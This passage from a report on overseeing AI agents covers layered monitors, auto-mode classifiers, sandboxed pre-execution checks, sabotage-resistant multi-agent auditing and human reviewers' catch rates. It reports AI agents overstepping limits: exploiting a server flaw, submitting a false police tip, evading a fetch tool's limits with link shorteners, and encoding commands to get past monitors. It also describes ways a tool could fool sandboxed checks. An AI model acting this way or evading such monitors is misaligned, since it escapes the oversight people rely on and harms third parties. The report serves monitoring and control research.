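The SWE-bench tests replayed old logs. Panda also ran five live comparisons on AppWorld, a simulated set of apps where agents carry out errands. On H100 graphics processors, GateAudit cut the running time by about 20%. None of the three comparisons on A100s stopped because of statistical evidence, so their savings came from the provisional results and from resuming paused runs instead of restarting them.

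Using fewer runs doesn't always cost less. Provisional results are expensive when the developer has to pay a commercial provider for the first steps of every run. With 12 candidates on SWE-bench, GateAudit cost between $2,149 and $2,289, depending on where the runs stopped, while a method without provisional results cost $2,046. With 40 candidates, the gap was at least $845. If the developer already has the partial runs from earlier work, GateAudit is cheaper.

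The provisional results also leave some runs with no chance of review, because GateAudit accepts every finished run as final. When Panda secretly corrupted 2% of those results in a contest between four candidates, the audit picked the wrong winner 31.5% of the time. Rechecking a random 150 of the 1,043 accepted results detected the corruption in 94% of trials, and the audit then picked no wrong winners. This recheck is effectively a sampling floor, and it added about 150 runs when nothing was wrong.

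### Why the best agent may still be unsafe

GateAudit guarantees only that the chosen agent would rank first if the developer completed the whole table. In two of the live comparisons, every candidate solved 0 of the 18 tasks, and the audit correctly certified a winner by the tie-break rule. A shop choosing between agents that mishandle 3%, 5% and 7% of complaints could likewise be almost certain it had found the best one, even though that agent's error rate would be three times the shop's 1% tolerance.

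The table also records only whether each task succeeded. Skipping a manager's approval can make success more likely, so choosing an agent by its success rate could favour the one the shop should trust least.

Even the ranking is specific to one set of runs on one kind of machine. On the H100, the winning candidate solved 7 of the 18 AppWorld tasks. On a different GPU, with the same model and tasks, tiny arithmetic differences changed the course of some runs. The same candidate solved 4 tasks, and another candidate won on a tie-break. Panda warns against reading the certificate as a claim about other hardware or unseen tasks.

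A team that picks its agent this way still has to audit the winner's transcripts against the team's written rules, and it should use new transcripts. The winner of a close comparison was usually somewhat lucky on the tasks that decided it, so its results on those tasks will tend to look better than its later work.

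## Automated checks that decide what gets closer review

Most teams monitor in layers, with a cheap check examining everything and a more expensive one examining only what the cheap check flagged. In Anthropic's wider search for break-ins, for example, Claude read only the 2% of transcripts that a simple scan had picked out. Layering saves a lot of money, but the later checks can't catch anything the first one misses.

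### Catch rates multiply

The shop's monitor catches 80 of the week's 100 bad transcripts and also flags 495 of the 9,900 acceptable ones. Suppose the shop passes those 575 to a stronger model, which catches 90% of the bad transcripts and wrongly flags 10% of the acceptable ones. It would flag 72 of the 80 bad transcripts and about 50 of the 495 acceptable ones. Together, the two checks would catch 72% of all bad transcripts (0.8 × 0.9) and wrongly flag 0.5% of all acceptable ones (0.05 × 0.1).

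Reviewers now have about 122 transcripts to read instead of 575, and more than half of those are bad. But the first monitor missed 20 bad transcripts, which never reach the stronger model, and the stronger model dropped eight more. Even if the second layer were perfect, only 80 bad transcripts would reach reviewers.

| Arrangement | Bad transcripts caught (of 100) | Acceptable ones flagged (of 9,900) | Hours to read all flags |
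|---|---|---|---|
| First monitor alone | 80 | 495 | 287 |
| Stronger model rechecks the flags | 72 | 50 | 61 |
| Looser first monitor (95% caught, 20% false alarms), then the stronger model | 85 or 86 | 198 | 142 |
| Both read everything, and either can flag | 98 | 1,436 | 767 |

The last row assumes the two monitors make mistakes independently. Monitors built on the same language model probably miss many of the same things, so the real gain would be smaller.

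The third row is usually the best way to use layers. The shop sets the cheap check to flag more, so that it misses little, then uses the expensive check to remove the false alarms.

The flagged transcripts that the stronger model cleared also deserve some review. It cleared about 453, and 8 of those (1.8%) are bad, compared with 0.2% of the transcripts that the first monitor never flagged. Reading a random cleared transcript is therefore about eight times as likely to turn up a miss as reading a random unflagged one.

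### Claude Code's auto mode

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. It originally asked for permission before doing either. Users approved 93% of these requests, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* warns that people who get so many requests stop paying close attention to them. Auto mode replaces most of these requests with automated decisions about single steps. It is now the default mode for interactive terminal sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

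Auto mode sorts each action into one of three tiers:

1. Reading and searching go ahead without a check, as does anything the user has specifically allowed. Auto mode suspends very broad permissions, such as one to run any shell command, because they would let the most dangerous actions skip the classifier.
2. Edits to files inside the project folder also go ahead without a check, since version control keeps a history in which a person can review them later.
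3. Everything else goes to a classifier before it runs. This includes shell commands, web requests, outside services and work handed to other agents.

The classifier is a language model that works in two stages. Stage one is instructed to err on the side of blocking and outputs only a yes or no. Most actions pass this stage and run immediately. If stage one flags an action, stage two reads the same material and reasons about it before deciding.

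Both stages read only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own commentary so that it can't lead the classifier to a bad decision, and removes tool results because they may contain planted instructions. In tests, adding this material back made the classifier worse at catching real cases. Removing the commentary looks sensible, since written reasoning also misled other Anthropic monitors in tests on the break-ins. Anthropic found that the auto-mode classifiers would have blocked two of the three incidents it studied in depth.

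The company measured each stage on three sets of actions. In "overeager" actions, the agent tried to help but went beyond what the user had authorised.

| Test set | Error measured | Stage one alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff | false alarms | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

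Out of 10,000 acceptable actions, stage one would flag 850, and stage two would clear all but 40 of them. Stage one caught 93.4% of the overeager actions, and stage two kept the flag on about 89% of those, which gives the overall catch rate of 83%.

Anthropic accepted the extra misses because false alarms accumulate over a long run. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 50 acceptable actions is 98.8% with stage one alone and 18% with both stages. After a block, the agent receives the reason and can try a safer approach. A person takes over only after three blocks in a row or 20 in total.

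In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as authorised by the user. For example, a user might ask an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the agent might overwrite the project's shared history, which the user had not asked for.

### How much 52 cases can show

Auto mode missed about nine of 52 overeager actions, a miss rate of 17%. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 8% to 30%, so auto mode may miss as few as one overeager action in 12 or as many as nearly one in three. Narrowing the interval to five points either side would take around 220 actions.

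The figure for stage one is just as uncertain. It is presumably an average over repeated runs, since 6.6% of 52 actions is 3.4, which isn't a whole number. The direction of the change is clear, because stage two can only release actions that stage one flagged.

The interval also accounts only for chance, and the 52 actions weren't a random sample. Anthropic collected them from sessions where an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards. The set is missing overeager actions that nobody noticed, which may well be harder for a classifier to detect too.

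The miss rate also depends on the kind of work. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) independently tested auto mode on deliberately ambiguous requests. Auto mode let most of the unauthorised actions through, partly because many were file edits that never reached the classifier. A better classifier would not catch any action that a rule exempts from its review.

### A second layer that reads something new

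Stage two of auto mode uses more reasoning than stage one but has the same information. This is a problem when the text of a command doesn't show what it will do. For example, `make clean` is a standard command for deleting temporary build files, but it does whatever the project's build file specifies, which could include deleting the source code.

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Caper, a system that runs each command before judging it. Caper takes a snapshot of the agent's isolated workspace, runs the command with the network disconnected, and compiles a short report of which files changed, which secrets the command read and which connections it attempted. A language model then compares the report with the user's request. If the model approves, Caper keeps the changes; otherwise it restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

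The team tested this on 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command secretly deletes or overwrites a file. Each task had a safe version with the same request and command, but the command ran harmless code, so a check that reads only the request and the command cannot tell the two versions apart.

| Check before the command takes effect | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
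|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Caper's model, reading the dialogue only | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| Caper's model, also predicting the effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| Caper's model, with the observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Without the report, the model could prevent most of the harm only by also blocking most of the safe commands. Predicting the effects prevented slightly more harm than observing them, but it did not reduce false alarms. Auto mode ran here with an OpenAI model as its classifier instead of Anthropic's, so the results in its row may not match the performance of the product people use.

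The tests don't include an adversary who knows about Caper. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a tool could detect the isolated workspace and do nothing harmful there, or could spread the damage over several commands that each look harmless, as in the split lamp refund.

### OpenAI's monitoring of its coding agents

OpenAI checks whole transcripts from the coding agents its staff use. In March 2026 it reported that a language model, GPT-5.4 Thinking at the time, read the full record of each session afterward, including the agent's reasoning, and that the more serious cases went to people within 30 minutes. The system covered all but about 0.1% of this traffic. It found agents encoding commands to get past monitors and trying to upload files to the public internet, but no sabotage or scheming.

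Across tens of millions of transcripts, OpenAI's monitor raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, or one per 20,000 transcripts if the total was 20 million. The number of alerts depends on the monitor's catch rate as well as on how often agents misbehave, so OpenAI can't tell from that number alone how many cases the monitor missed. If all 1,000 alerts were correct, the monitor missed 250 moderate cases if it catches 80% of them, and 99,000 if it catches 1%.

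OpenAI had one outside check on its monitor, which had flagged everything that employees independently reported. This is some evidence that the monitor works, but it has the same weakness as Anthropic's 52 actions, because employees report only what they notice.

Reviewing a random sample of the unflagged transcripts would test the monitor on cases nobody had noticed. The table shows how much reviewers could conclude at a 5% risk limit if every transcript in the sample were clean, again assuming 20 million transcripts and half an hour to read each one.

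| Clean random reads | Reviewer-hours | Missed cases it would rule out | Catch rate it would establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 150 | 200,000 or more | above 0.5% |
| 2,995 | 1,498 | 20,000 or more | above 5% |
| about 60,000 | 30,000 | 1,000 or more | above 50% |

Showing that the monitor catches even half of the moderate cases would take about 15 people working for a year. The shop's check takes less work because its bad transcripts are more common. If reviewers read 299 of its 9,425 unflagged transcripts at random and find no bad ones, at most 94 bad ones are left there. The monitor caught 80, so its catch rate would be at least 46%.

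A smaller sample would still help OpenAI find common problems that nobody had thought to look for. If one in 1,000 unflagged transcripts contained an unfamiliar kind of misbehaviour, a random sample of 2,995 of them would have a 95% chance of including at least one example, though the reviewer would still have to recognise it.

Using several different monitors also helps. An OpenAI researcher has said that the company runs other models, including older ones, over each transcript. This is the "either can flag" arrangement from the shop's table. It can catch problems that one monitor missed, which rechecking flags can't do. It also offers some protection if the newest model turns out to be lenient towards copies of itself.

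### A quick read first, or every step?

People can work in layers too. A reviewer could read each transcript as a whole, in 30 minutes, and check every step only in the ones that look suspicious, which takes another 52 minutes. If a share f of transcripts looks suspicious, the average time is 30 + 52f minutes. Checking every step of every transcript takes 52 minutes, so reading first is quicker when

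f < (52 − 30) ÷ 52, or 42%

Suppose 10% look suspicious. The average is then 35.2 minutes, and 250 hours cover 426 transcripts instead of 288.

This comparison counts only time, and the quick read will miss some bad transcripts that a check of every step would have caught. If the shop cares about the number of bad transcripts found per hour, it should read first only when

f < catch rate of the quick read − 30/52

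With a catch rate of 70%, the limit drops from 42% to 12%. At f = 10%, the 426 transcripts are worth about 298 fully checked ones, only slightly more than the 288 the shop could have checked step by step without the quick read. If the catch rate is below 58%, adding the quick read is never better by this measure than checking transcripts step by step from the start.

A monitor's first pass takes no reviewer time, so the 30 minutes drop out of the calculation, and the condition becomes that f, the share of transcripts flagged, is less than the monitor's catch rate. Any monitor that does better than flagging at random meets this condition. The shop's monitor flags 5.75% of transcripts and catches 80% of the bad ones, so each hour of step checking finds about 14 times as many bad transcripts as it would without the flags. The small Llama model in Mohammadi's experiment flagged nearly everything,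 so it would save no reviewer time.

These rules are for finding bad transcripts. To support a claim about the whole week, the shop still needs its random sample and sampling floor.

### Checks before an action and checks after the run

Some steps can't wait for a transcript review. *Blocking at the Boundary* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives a workable definition of the steps to consider checking in advance. A "boundary action" is a pending message or tool call that could change another system, send information to someone else, make a lasting change to stored data, or deliver the final result. The definition depends on what the action could do, not on which tool the agent uses. The auditor receives the original task, the record so far and the pending action, and must pass or block the action without knowing its result.

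In the lamp transcript, the two refunds, the email and the final reply are boundary actions. The look-ups are not.

Checking all of these actions by hand isn't feasible. If three of every 50 steps in the shop's transcripts are boundary actions, there are 30,000 a week, and checking them at 3 minutes each would take 1,500 hours. An automated check could handle them, but its false alarms would hold up real customers, so a low false-alarm rate matters more for a live check than for a weekly review. At auto mode's rate of 0.4%, the check would wrongly block about 120 actions a week, which a person could sort out in six hours. At stage one's rate of 8.5%, it would wrongly block 2,550, which would take 127 hours.

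The shop can reduce the load further by asking which boundary actions it could undo.

| Action | Can the shop undo it? | When to check |
|---|---|---|
| Looks up an order | nothing to undo | in the transcript, afterwards |
| Changes a delivery address | yes, until the parcel leaves | the same day |
| Issues a refund | usually, until the money arrives | before the provider pays out |
| Sends a customer's details to another company | no | before it runs |
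| Deletes records that have no backup | no | before it runs |

A reversible action can still cause harm if nobody reverses it. Wu and colleagues also tested YoloFS, which lets each command run and then shows the agent what changed so that the agent can undo it. On the 102 dangerous tasks, the agent undid something in 66 runs, and only 3 of those ended in harm. It undid nothing in the other 36 runs, and 33 of those ended in harm. With Caper's advance check, fewer tasks ended in harm than with YoloFS (7.8% against 35.3%), and more were completed safely (60.8% against 22.5%).

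On a separate set of 682 coding tasks, YoloFS left slightly more harm than no check at all, 21.2% compared with 19.7%. Wu and colleagues explain that nobody can take back a password once the agent has sent it somewhere. That is true, but a gap of 1.5 points on 682 tasks could easily be chance.

### The October 2026 incidents

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) shows the consequences of late checks. It describes Claude models exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, getting around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and using link-shortening services to evade limits on a web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less serious than the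 earlier break-ins.

The form contained the false tip to the Philadelphia police. Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, one of which was about an unsolved murder. The model wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the scene, although the page gave no description of the killer. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

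A transcript review the same evening would have let Anthropic warn the police within hours, but the murder tip would already have been in their system. A check before submission could have stopped it, but would have needed a better rule than Claude's instructions. Those told Claude not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but they didn't rule out submitting forms. A classifier that compared the action with those instructions might have allowed it. A blunter rule, such as holding every form submission to a site outside a list of test pages, would have stopped the tip without anyone having to judge its content.

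In the link-shortening cases, by contrast, a single request for a shortened link looks ordinary, and the problem is clear only to someone who also sees that the tool had refused the original address. Fetching a public page rarely does lasting damage, so it is probably best to catch this in a transcript review. Running commands on somebody else's server, however, needs a check beforehand.

Anthropic has turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. This is the most dependable advance check, but also the most limiting, since some evaluations need the internet.

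### Placing a fixed number of checks in a multi-agent run

When several agents work together, one can build on another's mistake. Whenever an agent hands work to a helper, auto mode checks the instructions before the helper receives them, because the helper will treat them as if they came from the user. It then reviews the helper's full list of actions before the results go back to the first agent.

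Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *BRA-Audit*, instead choose where to check as the work goes along. Their system treats the run as a graph, in which each message or tool result is an item and an arrow links it to every later item that uses it. Each item gets an exposure score:

exposure = rounds since the last check of the agent that produced it × (1 + number of later items that depend on it)

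An item's exposure also includes the exposure of everything that feeds into it, unless a check comes between them. The system is designed to reduce the total exposure across all items. Suppose one agent's notes feed a summary, which feeds a draft, which feeds a final report, and each agent was last checked one round ago.

| Item | Its own exposure | Unchecked exposure reaching it | Later items | Reduction from a check here |
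|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes | 4 | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| Summary | 3 | 7 | 2 | 14 |
| Draft | 2 | 9 | 1 | 9 |
| Report | 1 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The total is 4 + 7 + 9 + 10 = 30. In a simple chain, checking an item lowers the total by the unchecked exposure reaching that item times the number of later items. The best place for one check is therefore the summary, which lowers the total by 14, to 16. If the drafting agent had gone five rounds without a check, the draft's own exposure would be 10, and checking the draft would be the better choice because it would lower the total by 17.

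The placement rule is greedy. It picks the item with the largest reduction, recalculates, and repeats until it has used up the budget for that round. Each check covers everything that led to the chosen item since the previous check, so the auditing model reads a stretch of the record rather than a single step. If it finds a problem, the system discards and redoes only that stretch. In one of the shop's 50-step transcripts, with each step depending on the one before, the rule would put its first check at step 21.

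Wang and colleagues tested this with a fifth of the agents instructed to sabotage the work. The tests were the AgentsNet coordination puzzles, 150 reasoning questions from BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), and a task in which agents develop research ideas together. In its main setting, BRA-Audit checked 40% of the candidate items on BBH and the research task.

| Method | AgentsNet: score, tokens | BBH: accuracy, tokens | Research: score, tokens |
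|---|---|---|---|
| No sabotage, no checks | 0.816, 26,700 | 92.0%, 5,400 | 0.897, 23,000 |
| Sabotage, no checks | 0.441, 39,500 | 39.3%, 6,800 | 0.377, 29,100 |
| AuditAgent (round-level checks) | 0.714, 48,400 | 80.7%, 7,500 | 0.730, 32,400 |
| PeerGuard (inspects agents every round) | 0.836, 65,800 | 88.7%, 10,100 | 0.908, 47,300 |
| BRA-Audit | 0.821, 54,500 | 86.0%, 8,200 | 0.902, 38,500 |

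BRA-Audit scored slightly below PeerGuard on all three and used 17% to 19% fewer tokens. Wang and colleagues argue that checking only at the end would be worse, because the auditor would have to find the fault in a long record and more of the work would have to be redone. That is plausible, but none of the methods they compared is labelled as an end-only check, so the results don't show whether they are right.

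Randomly placed checks provided much of the benefit. With the same 40% budget, they gave 82% accuracy on BBH, and placing checks by exposure score added four points, or about six questions. The exposure score added more on the research task, where random placement scored 0.821. Checking every item raised BBH accuracy only to 89.3% and raised false alarms on runs without sabotage from 4.7% to 12%.

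BRA-Audit minimises a score but guarantees nothing about the faults that remain. A total exposure of 16 isn't a probability, and because the checks aren't random, finding no faults in them puts no limit on the rate of faults elsewhere. The score also counts only damage that spreads to other items in the run. An email to a customer can't be taken back, but it may score low because no later items depend on it. In the final round, the system always checks the agent that produces the result, but it doesn't always check a payment or a deletion made halfway through. Users of this method would have to add their own compulsory checks for those actions.

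## Allowing for mistakes by reviewers

The claim that 299 clean reads rule out a bad rate of 1% assumes that reviewers recognise every bad transcript they read. Suppose instead that a share p of transcripts is bad and that reviewers have a catch rate of s. A random read then turns up a recognised fault with probability p × s, and clean reads can only limit that product. The lowest bad rate that 299 of them rule out is therefore

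1% ÷ s

With a catch rate of 50%, that is 2%. With the 13.6% catch rate that Anthropic measured for people approving commands, it is about 7.4%, so the shop's week could contain more than 700 bad transcripts.

To rule out 1% anyway, the shop has to multiply the tolerance by the catch rate in the sample-size formula:

n = ln(risk limit) ÷ ln(1 − tolerance × s)

| Catch rate | Bad rate that 299 clean reads rule out | Bad rate that 500 clean reads rule out | Clean reads needed to rule out 1% | Hours |
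|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.0% | 0.60% | 299 | 150 |
| 90% | 1.1% | 0.66% | 332 | 166 |
| 70% | 1.4% | 0.85% | 427 | 214 |
| 50% | 2.0% | 1.2% | 598 | 299 |
| 13.6% | 7.4% | 4.4% | 2,202 | 1,101 |

The running score needs the same change. With a reference rate of 0.2%, Wald's test needs 373 clean reads to pass a week if reviewers are perfect and 747 if they catch half of the problems. The shop should err on the low side when estimating s, the share of problems reviewers catch, even though this takes more time, because overstating s breaks the risk limit.

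Reviewers still miss bad transcripts when they read everything. Suppose a week has 10,000 transcripts, of which 120 are bad, and it should fail because the limit is 100. Reviewers with a 70% catch rate who read them all will find about 84, so the shop will pass the week unless it has lowered its limit to 70. If there is only one disaster, a reviewer with a 90% catch rate who reads every transcript still has a 10% chance of missing it. A second reader who makes independent mistakes would cut that to 1%, but would need another 5,000 hours.

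False alarms are easier to correct than missed problems, because the shop's panel can overrule a wrong flag but nobody looks again at a transcript that a reviewer wrongly cleared.

### One dangerous command in each session

The figure of 13.6% comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which compares people with auto mode, the classifier that vets Claude Code's actions. Through a research vendor, the company hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. They knew that somebody was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. (Approving it had no effect.)

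Anthropic published the totals and said that auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while allowing 6 that testers refused. The rest of the table follows by subtraction.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 (89.0%) | 116 | 1,053 |

The classifier, the testers or both caught 943 commands, or 89.6%. Adding a person to the classifier raised the catch rate by only 0.6 points. If their mistakes had been independent, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, instead of 6. It seems that people tended to miss the same commands as the classifier.

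This overlap matters for the shop's random sample of unflagged transcripts, which is meant to find what the monitor missed. The testers caught 13.6% of all dangerous commands but only 5% of those that auto mode allowed. A catch rate measured on a general mix of faults may therefore be too high for unflagged transcripts.

People also did worse as prompts accumulated. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have clicked faster from the start. With a catch rate of 5%, 299 clean reviews would rule out only bad rates of 20% or more.

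Anthropic was testing its own product, and the published comparison gives no false-alarm rates. A classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The testers were also working on a practice project, where a mistake would have had no consequences for them. In a blog post also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the software developer Willison (2026) accepts that constant approval requests wear people down, but notes that auto mode still missed 11%. He also wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about attacks hidden in web pages and files.

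Anthropic also examined real user sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged. Serious harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is consistent with the experiment, but users chose their own mode, a model graded the sessions, and flagged sessions aren't typical.

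The 13.6% figure is best treated as a warning that a person in the loop may catch very little. The shop shouldn't use it as the catch rate of its auditors. The testers were trying to finish a coding task and the prompt interrupted them, while an auditor's whole job is to look for faults, so auditors could catch more. But the command in the experiment was clearly dangerous, and many bad transcripts are much subtler, so auditors could also catch less.

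### People who check finished work

Studies of people checking completed work are closer to what the shop's reviewers do. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people Python tasks to complete with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct, failed visibly, or contained a silent defect that passed the available checks. Participants readily noticed the visible failures but often missed the silent defects, while remaining highly confident. Some ran only generic checks that could not have exposed the defect, and others misread evidence of it.

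In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied people using an agent that operates a web browser. One participant used the agent to order a pizza with two side dishes. The log listed three items as added to the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart held only two.

The team then built a new interface that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In a test with 12 people, it helped them find errors faster but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy. When they missed an error, they were more confident in the agent's answer than people using the old display. The sizes of these effects are uncertain with so few participants, but both studies suggest that the shop can't estimate reviewers' catch rate by asking how sure they are.

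### Why people reject plans more often than commands

Claude Code users approve 97% of individual permission requests but reject 39% of Claude's plans, according to Anthropic. People may review better when they see a larger unit of work, although these rates alone don't establish this. A plan shows what the agent is trying to do, which a single command often doesn't. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that developers' oversight of coding agents begins as early as configuration and planning, which suggests that they put effort into this stage.

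However, a rejection rate isn't a catch rate. If only 3% of commands deserve rejection, people could in principle reject exactly the right ones. (The tester experiment makes that hard to believe, but the approval statistics alone don't rule it out.) There are several other reasons why people might reject more plans:

- A plan can be unwelcome without being dangerous, because the user wanted a different design or forgot to mention something.
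- Changing a plan is cheap before the agent has done any work, while refusing a command interrupts a task that is under way.
- Users see far fewer plans than permission requests, so they have less chance to get into the habit of approving them.

A larger unit can make reviewers less critical. When participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' studies accepted a wrong answer, they often said that the agent had followed a "reasonable" process. Of three ways of summarising a run, the flowchart emphasised the process most, and participants found errors least often when using it. A plan also can't show faults in how the agent carries it out. For example, "refund the customer and let her know" would have been a good plan in the lamp transcript.

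Separating these explanations would require planting the same fault in plans, single steps and whole transcripts, assigning them to reviewers at random, and comparing the catch rates. Until someone runs that experiment, the gap between 39% and 3% is a good reason to ask people for fewer and more meaningful decisions, but weak evidence that whole-transcript review catches more faults.

### Why one error rate can't correct every agent's scores

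If people miss this much, a shop might prefer to have an AI judge everything and then correct for the judge's known mistakes. The standard correction is

bad rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

The shop's monitor, which has a catch rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, flagged 575 of 10,000 transcripts. The formula gives (5.75% − 5%) ÷ (80% − 5%), or 1%, which is correct.

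Now suppose that a new version of the agent mishandles 200 complaints a week but writes tidier notes, so the monitor's false-alarm rate falls to 4%. The monitor flags 552 transcripts, of which 160 are bad and 392 are acceptable. With the old error rates, the formula gives a corrected estimate of 0.7%, which is below the tolerance even though the number of bad transcripts has doubled. When faults are rare, a change of one percentage point in the false-alarm rate is enough to cause this error, even if the catch rate stays the same.

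Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, derive the size of this error. Their formula is for success rates:

bias = [θ × (a − a₀) + (1 − θ) × (s₀ − s)] ÷ (a₀ + s₀ − 1)

Here θ is the agent's true success rate, a is the share of its successes that the judge accepts, and s is the share of its failures that the judge rejects. The symbols a₀ and s₀ are the same two shares on the transcripts used to calibrate the judge. (The paper uses s and t where this version has a and s.)

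The estimate is too high if the judge accepts more of this agent's successes, or more of its failures, than it did in calibration. Dividing by a₀ + s₀ − 1 magnifies the error, especially for a weak judge. For the shop's new agent, the bias is 0.98 × 0.01 ÷ 0.75, so the estimated share of acceptable transcripts is 1.3 percentage points too high. The estimates rank two agents in the wrong order if the worse agent's bias exceeds the better agent's by more than the true gap between the agents.

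This can happen even if the judge isn't told which agent it is grading, because different agents produce different transcripts. Running the judge several times and taking the majority answer doesn't always fix this. If the judge is right 40% of the time on a certain kind of transcript, the majority of three independent answers is right only 35% of the time.

*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) measured how much error rates vary in practice. Three AI judges assessed code changes from 35 agents, and Li compared their verdicts with the results of the software's tests. GPT-6 Sol, the strictest judge, accepted 2% of one agent's failed changes and 69% of another's. On the same tasks, the judges accepted failures from the stronger half of the agents 21 to 26 percentage points more often than failures from the weaker half. The judges saw only the finished code, so a full transcript might have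 helped them. Still, the results suggest that a team that upgrades its agent but keeps its old monitor may miss a larger share of failures.

Li also corrected each new version's score using the previous version's error rates. This raised the average error in comparing the two versions from 3.8 points to 19.5. The correction also magnifies sampling noise, so changes in error rates may not explain the whole increase.

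The choice of judge can also change which agent ranks first. Huang (2026), in *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, gives an example from AgentRewardBench, a collection of web-agent transcripts with expert labels. The experts' labels ranked Claude 3.7 Sonnet first, while a GPT-4o-mini judge ranked GPT-4o first. The mistake looks smaller in Li's analysis of the benchmark, where the experts' success rates for the two agents differ by only 1.7 points.

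### Random human audits of an AI judge

Instead of carrying old error rates over to a new agent, Ameur and colleagues recommend that people audit a random sample of that agent's own transcripts. The auditor can combine these reviews with the judge's verdicts through a method called augmented inverse-probability weighting:

1. Use the judge's verdicts and other features to predict the outcome of every transcript.
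2. Choose transcripts for human review at random, with known chances.
3. For each reviewed transcript, subtract the prediction from the true outcome and divide the difference by the chance of review.
4. Add these corrections to the predictions and average over all transcripts.

Suppose a judge predicts that a transcript has a 1% chance of being bad, and the transcript has a 3% chance of being reviewed. If it is bad and a reviewer reads it, it counts as 0.01 + 0.99 ÷ 0.03, or about 33. If nobody reads it, it counts as 0.01. On average, a bad transcript counts as exactly 1. This is true for any prediction that doesn't use the transcript's own review. A poor judge therefore makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

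Ameur and colleagues tested this on four semi-synthetic agents, with 250 repetitions. They gave the standard correction an advantage by supplying the judge's exact average error rates from calibration.

| Method | Average error | Largest average bias for any agent | 95% intervals that contained the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| One correction for all agents | 16.8 points | 24.5 points | 1.6% |
| Random audit, equal chances | 2.3 points | under 0.3 points | 93.9% |
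| Random audit, chances set by the rule below | 2.1 points | under 0.3 points | 95.0% |

The single correction never put the four agents in the right order. Measuring the judge's error rates separately for each type of transcript is a natural improvement, but it takes many labels. With 48 types, defined by length, task and use of tools, 600 calibration labels adequately covered only 21% of the new agent's transcripts. Even 4,800 labels covered only 80%, and the average error was still 7.7 points. Auditing a random 12% of the new agent's transcripts kept the average error at about 2 points.

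A panel of three AI judges can, in theory, estimate its own error rates without human labels if the judges' mistakes are independent. In the simulations, the panel's average error rose from 0.9 to 3.4 points as the mistakes became more alike, while a 10% human audit kept it below 1 point.

The rule for allocating reviews is Neyman's, with a sampling floor:

chance of review = λ × √(p × (1 − p)), but never below the floor or above 1

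where p is the transcript's predicted chance of being bad, and λ is whatever number makes the total fit the budget. Suppose the shop has 500 reads and a floor of 2%.

| Group | Transcripts | Predicted bad rate | Reads without the floor | Reads with the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 200 | 20% | 66 | 57 |
| Ordinary | 4,800 | 1% | 393 | 343 |
| Looks very safe | 5,000 | 0.01% | 41 | 100 |

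Ameur and colleagues estimate the bad rates from a first random wave of audits and apply the rule to a second wave. In their simulations, even the ideal allocation would have reduced the variance only from 1.077 to 1, and with 20,000 transcripts the two-wave method achieved almost none of that reduction. The shop might gain more because its bad transcripts are concentrated in the flagged group, but choosing audits with equal probability is a sensible place to start.

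Ameur and colleagues also simulated auditors who check their results after every transcript, using 200 streams of up to 3,000 transcripts each. Ordinary 95% intervals contained the true rate at every check in only 53.5% of the streams, compared with 99.5% for a confidence sequence. A confidence sequence is the set of rates that an e-process hasn't yet ruled out. At a 5% risk limit, these are the rates whose score is still below 20. By the end, the confidence sequence was wider on average than the ordinary interval. It also requires a stable target, so the shop would have to start a new one whenever it updates the agent.

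None of this has been tested on real agents with live AI judges, and all of it assumes that the human labels are correct. A random audit can remove an AI judge's bias, but if human reviewers miss half the faults, the combined estimate will leave them out too.

### Do longer transcripts cause more mistakes?

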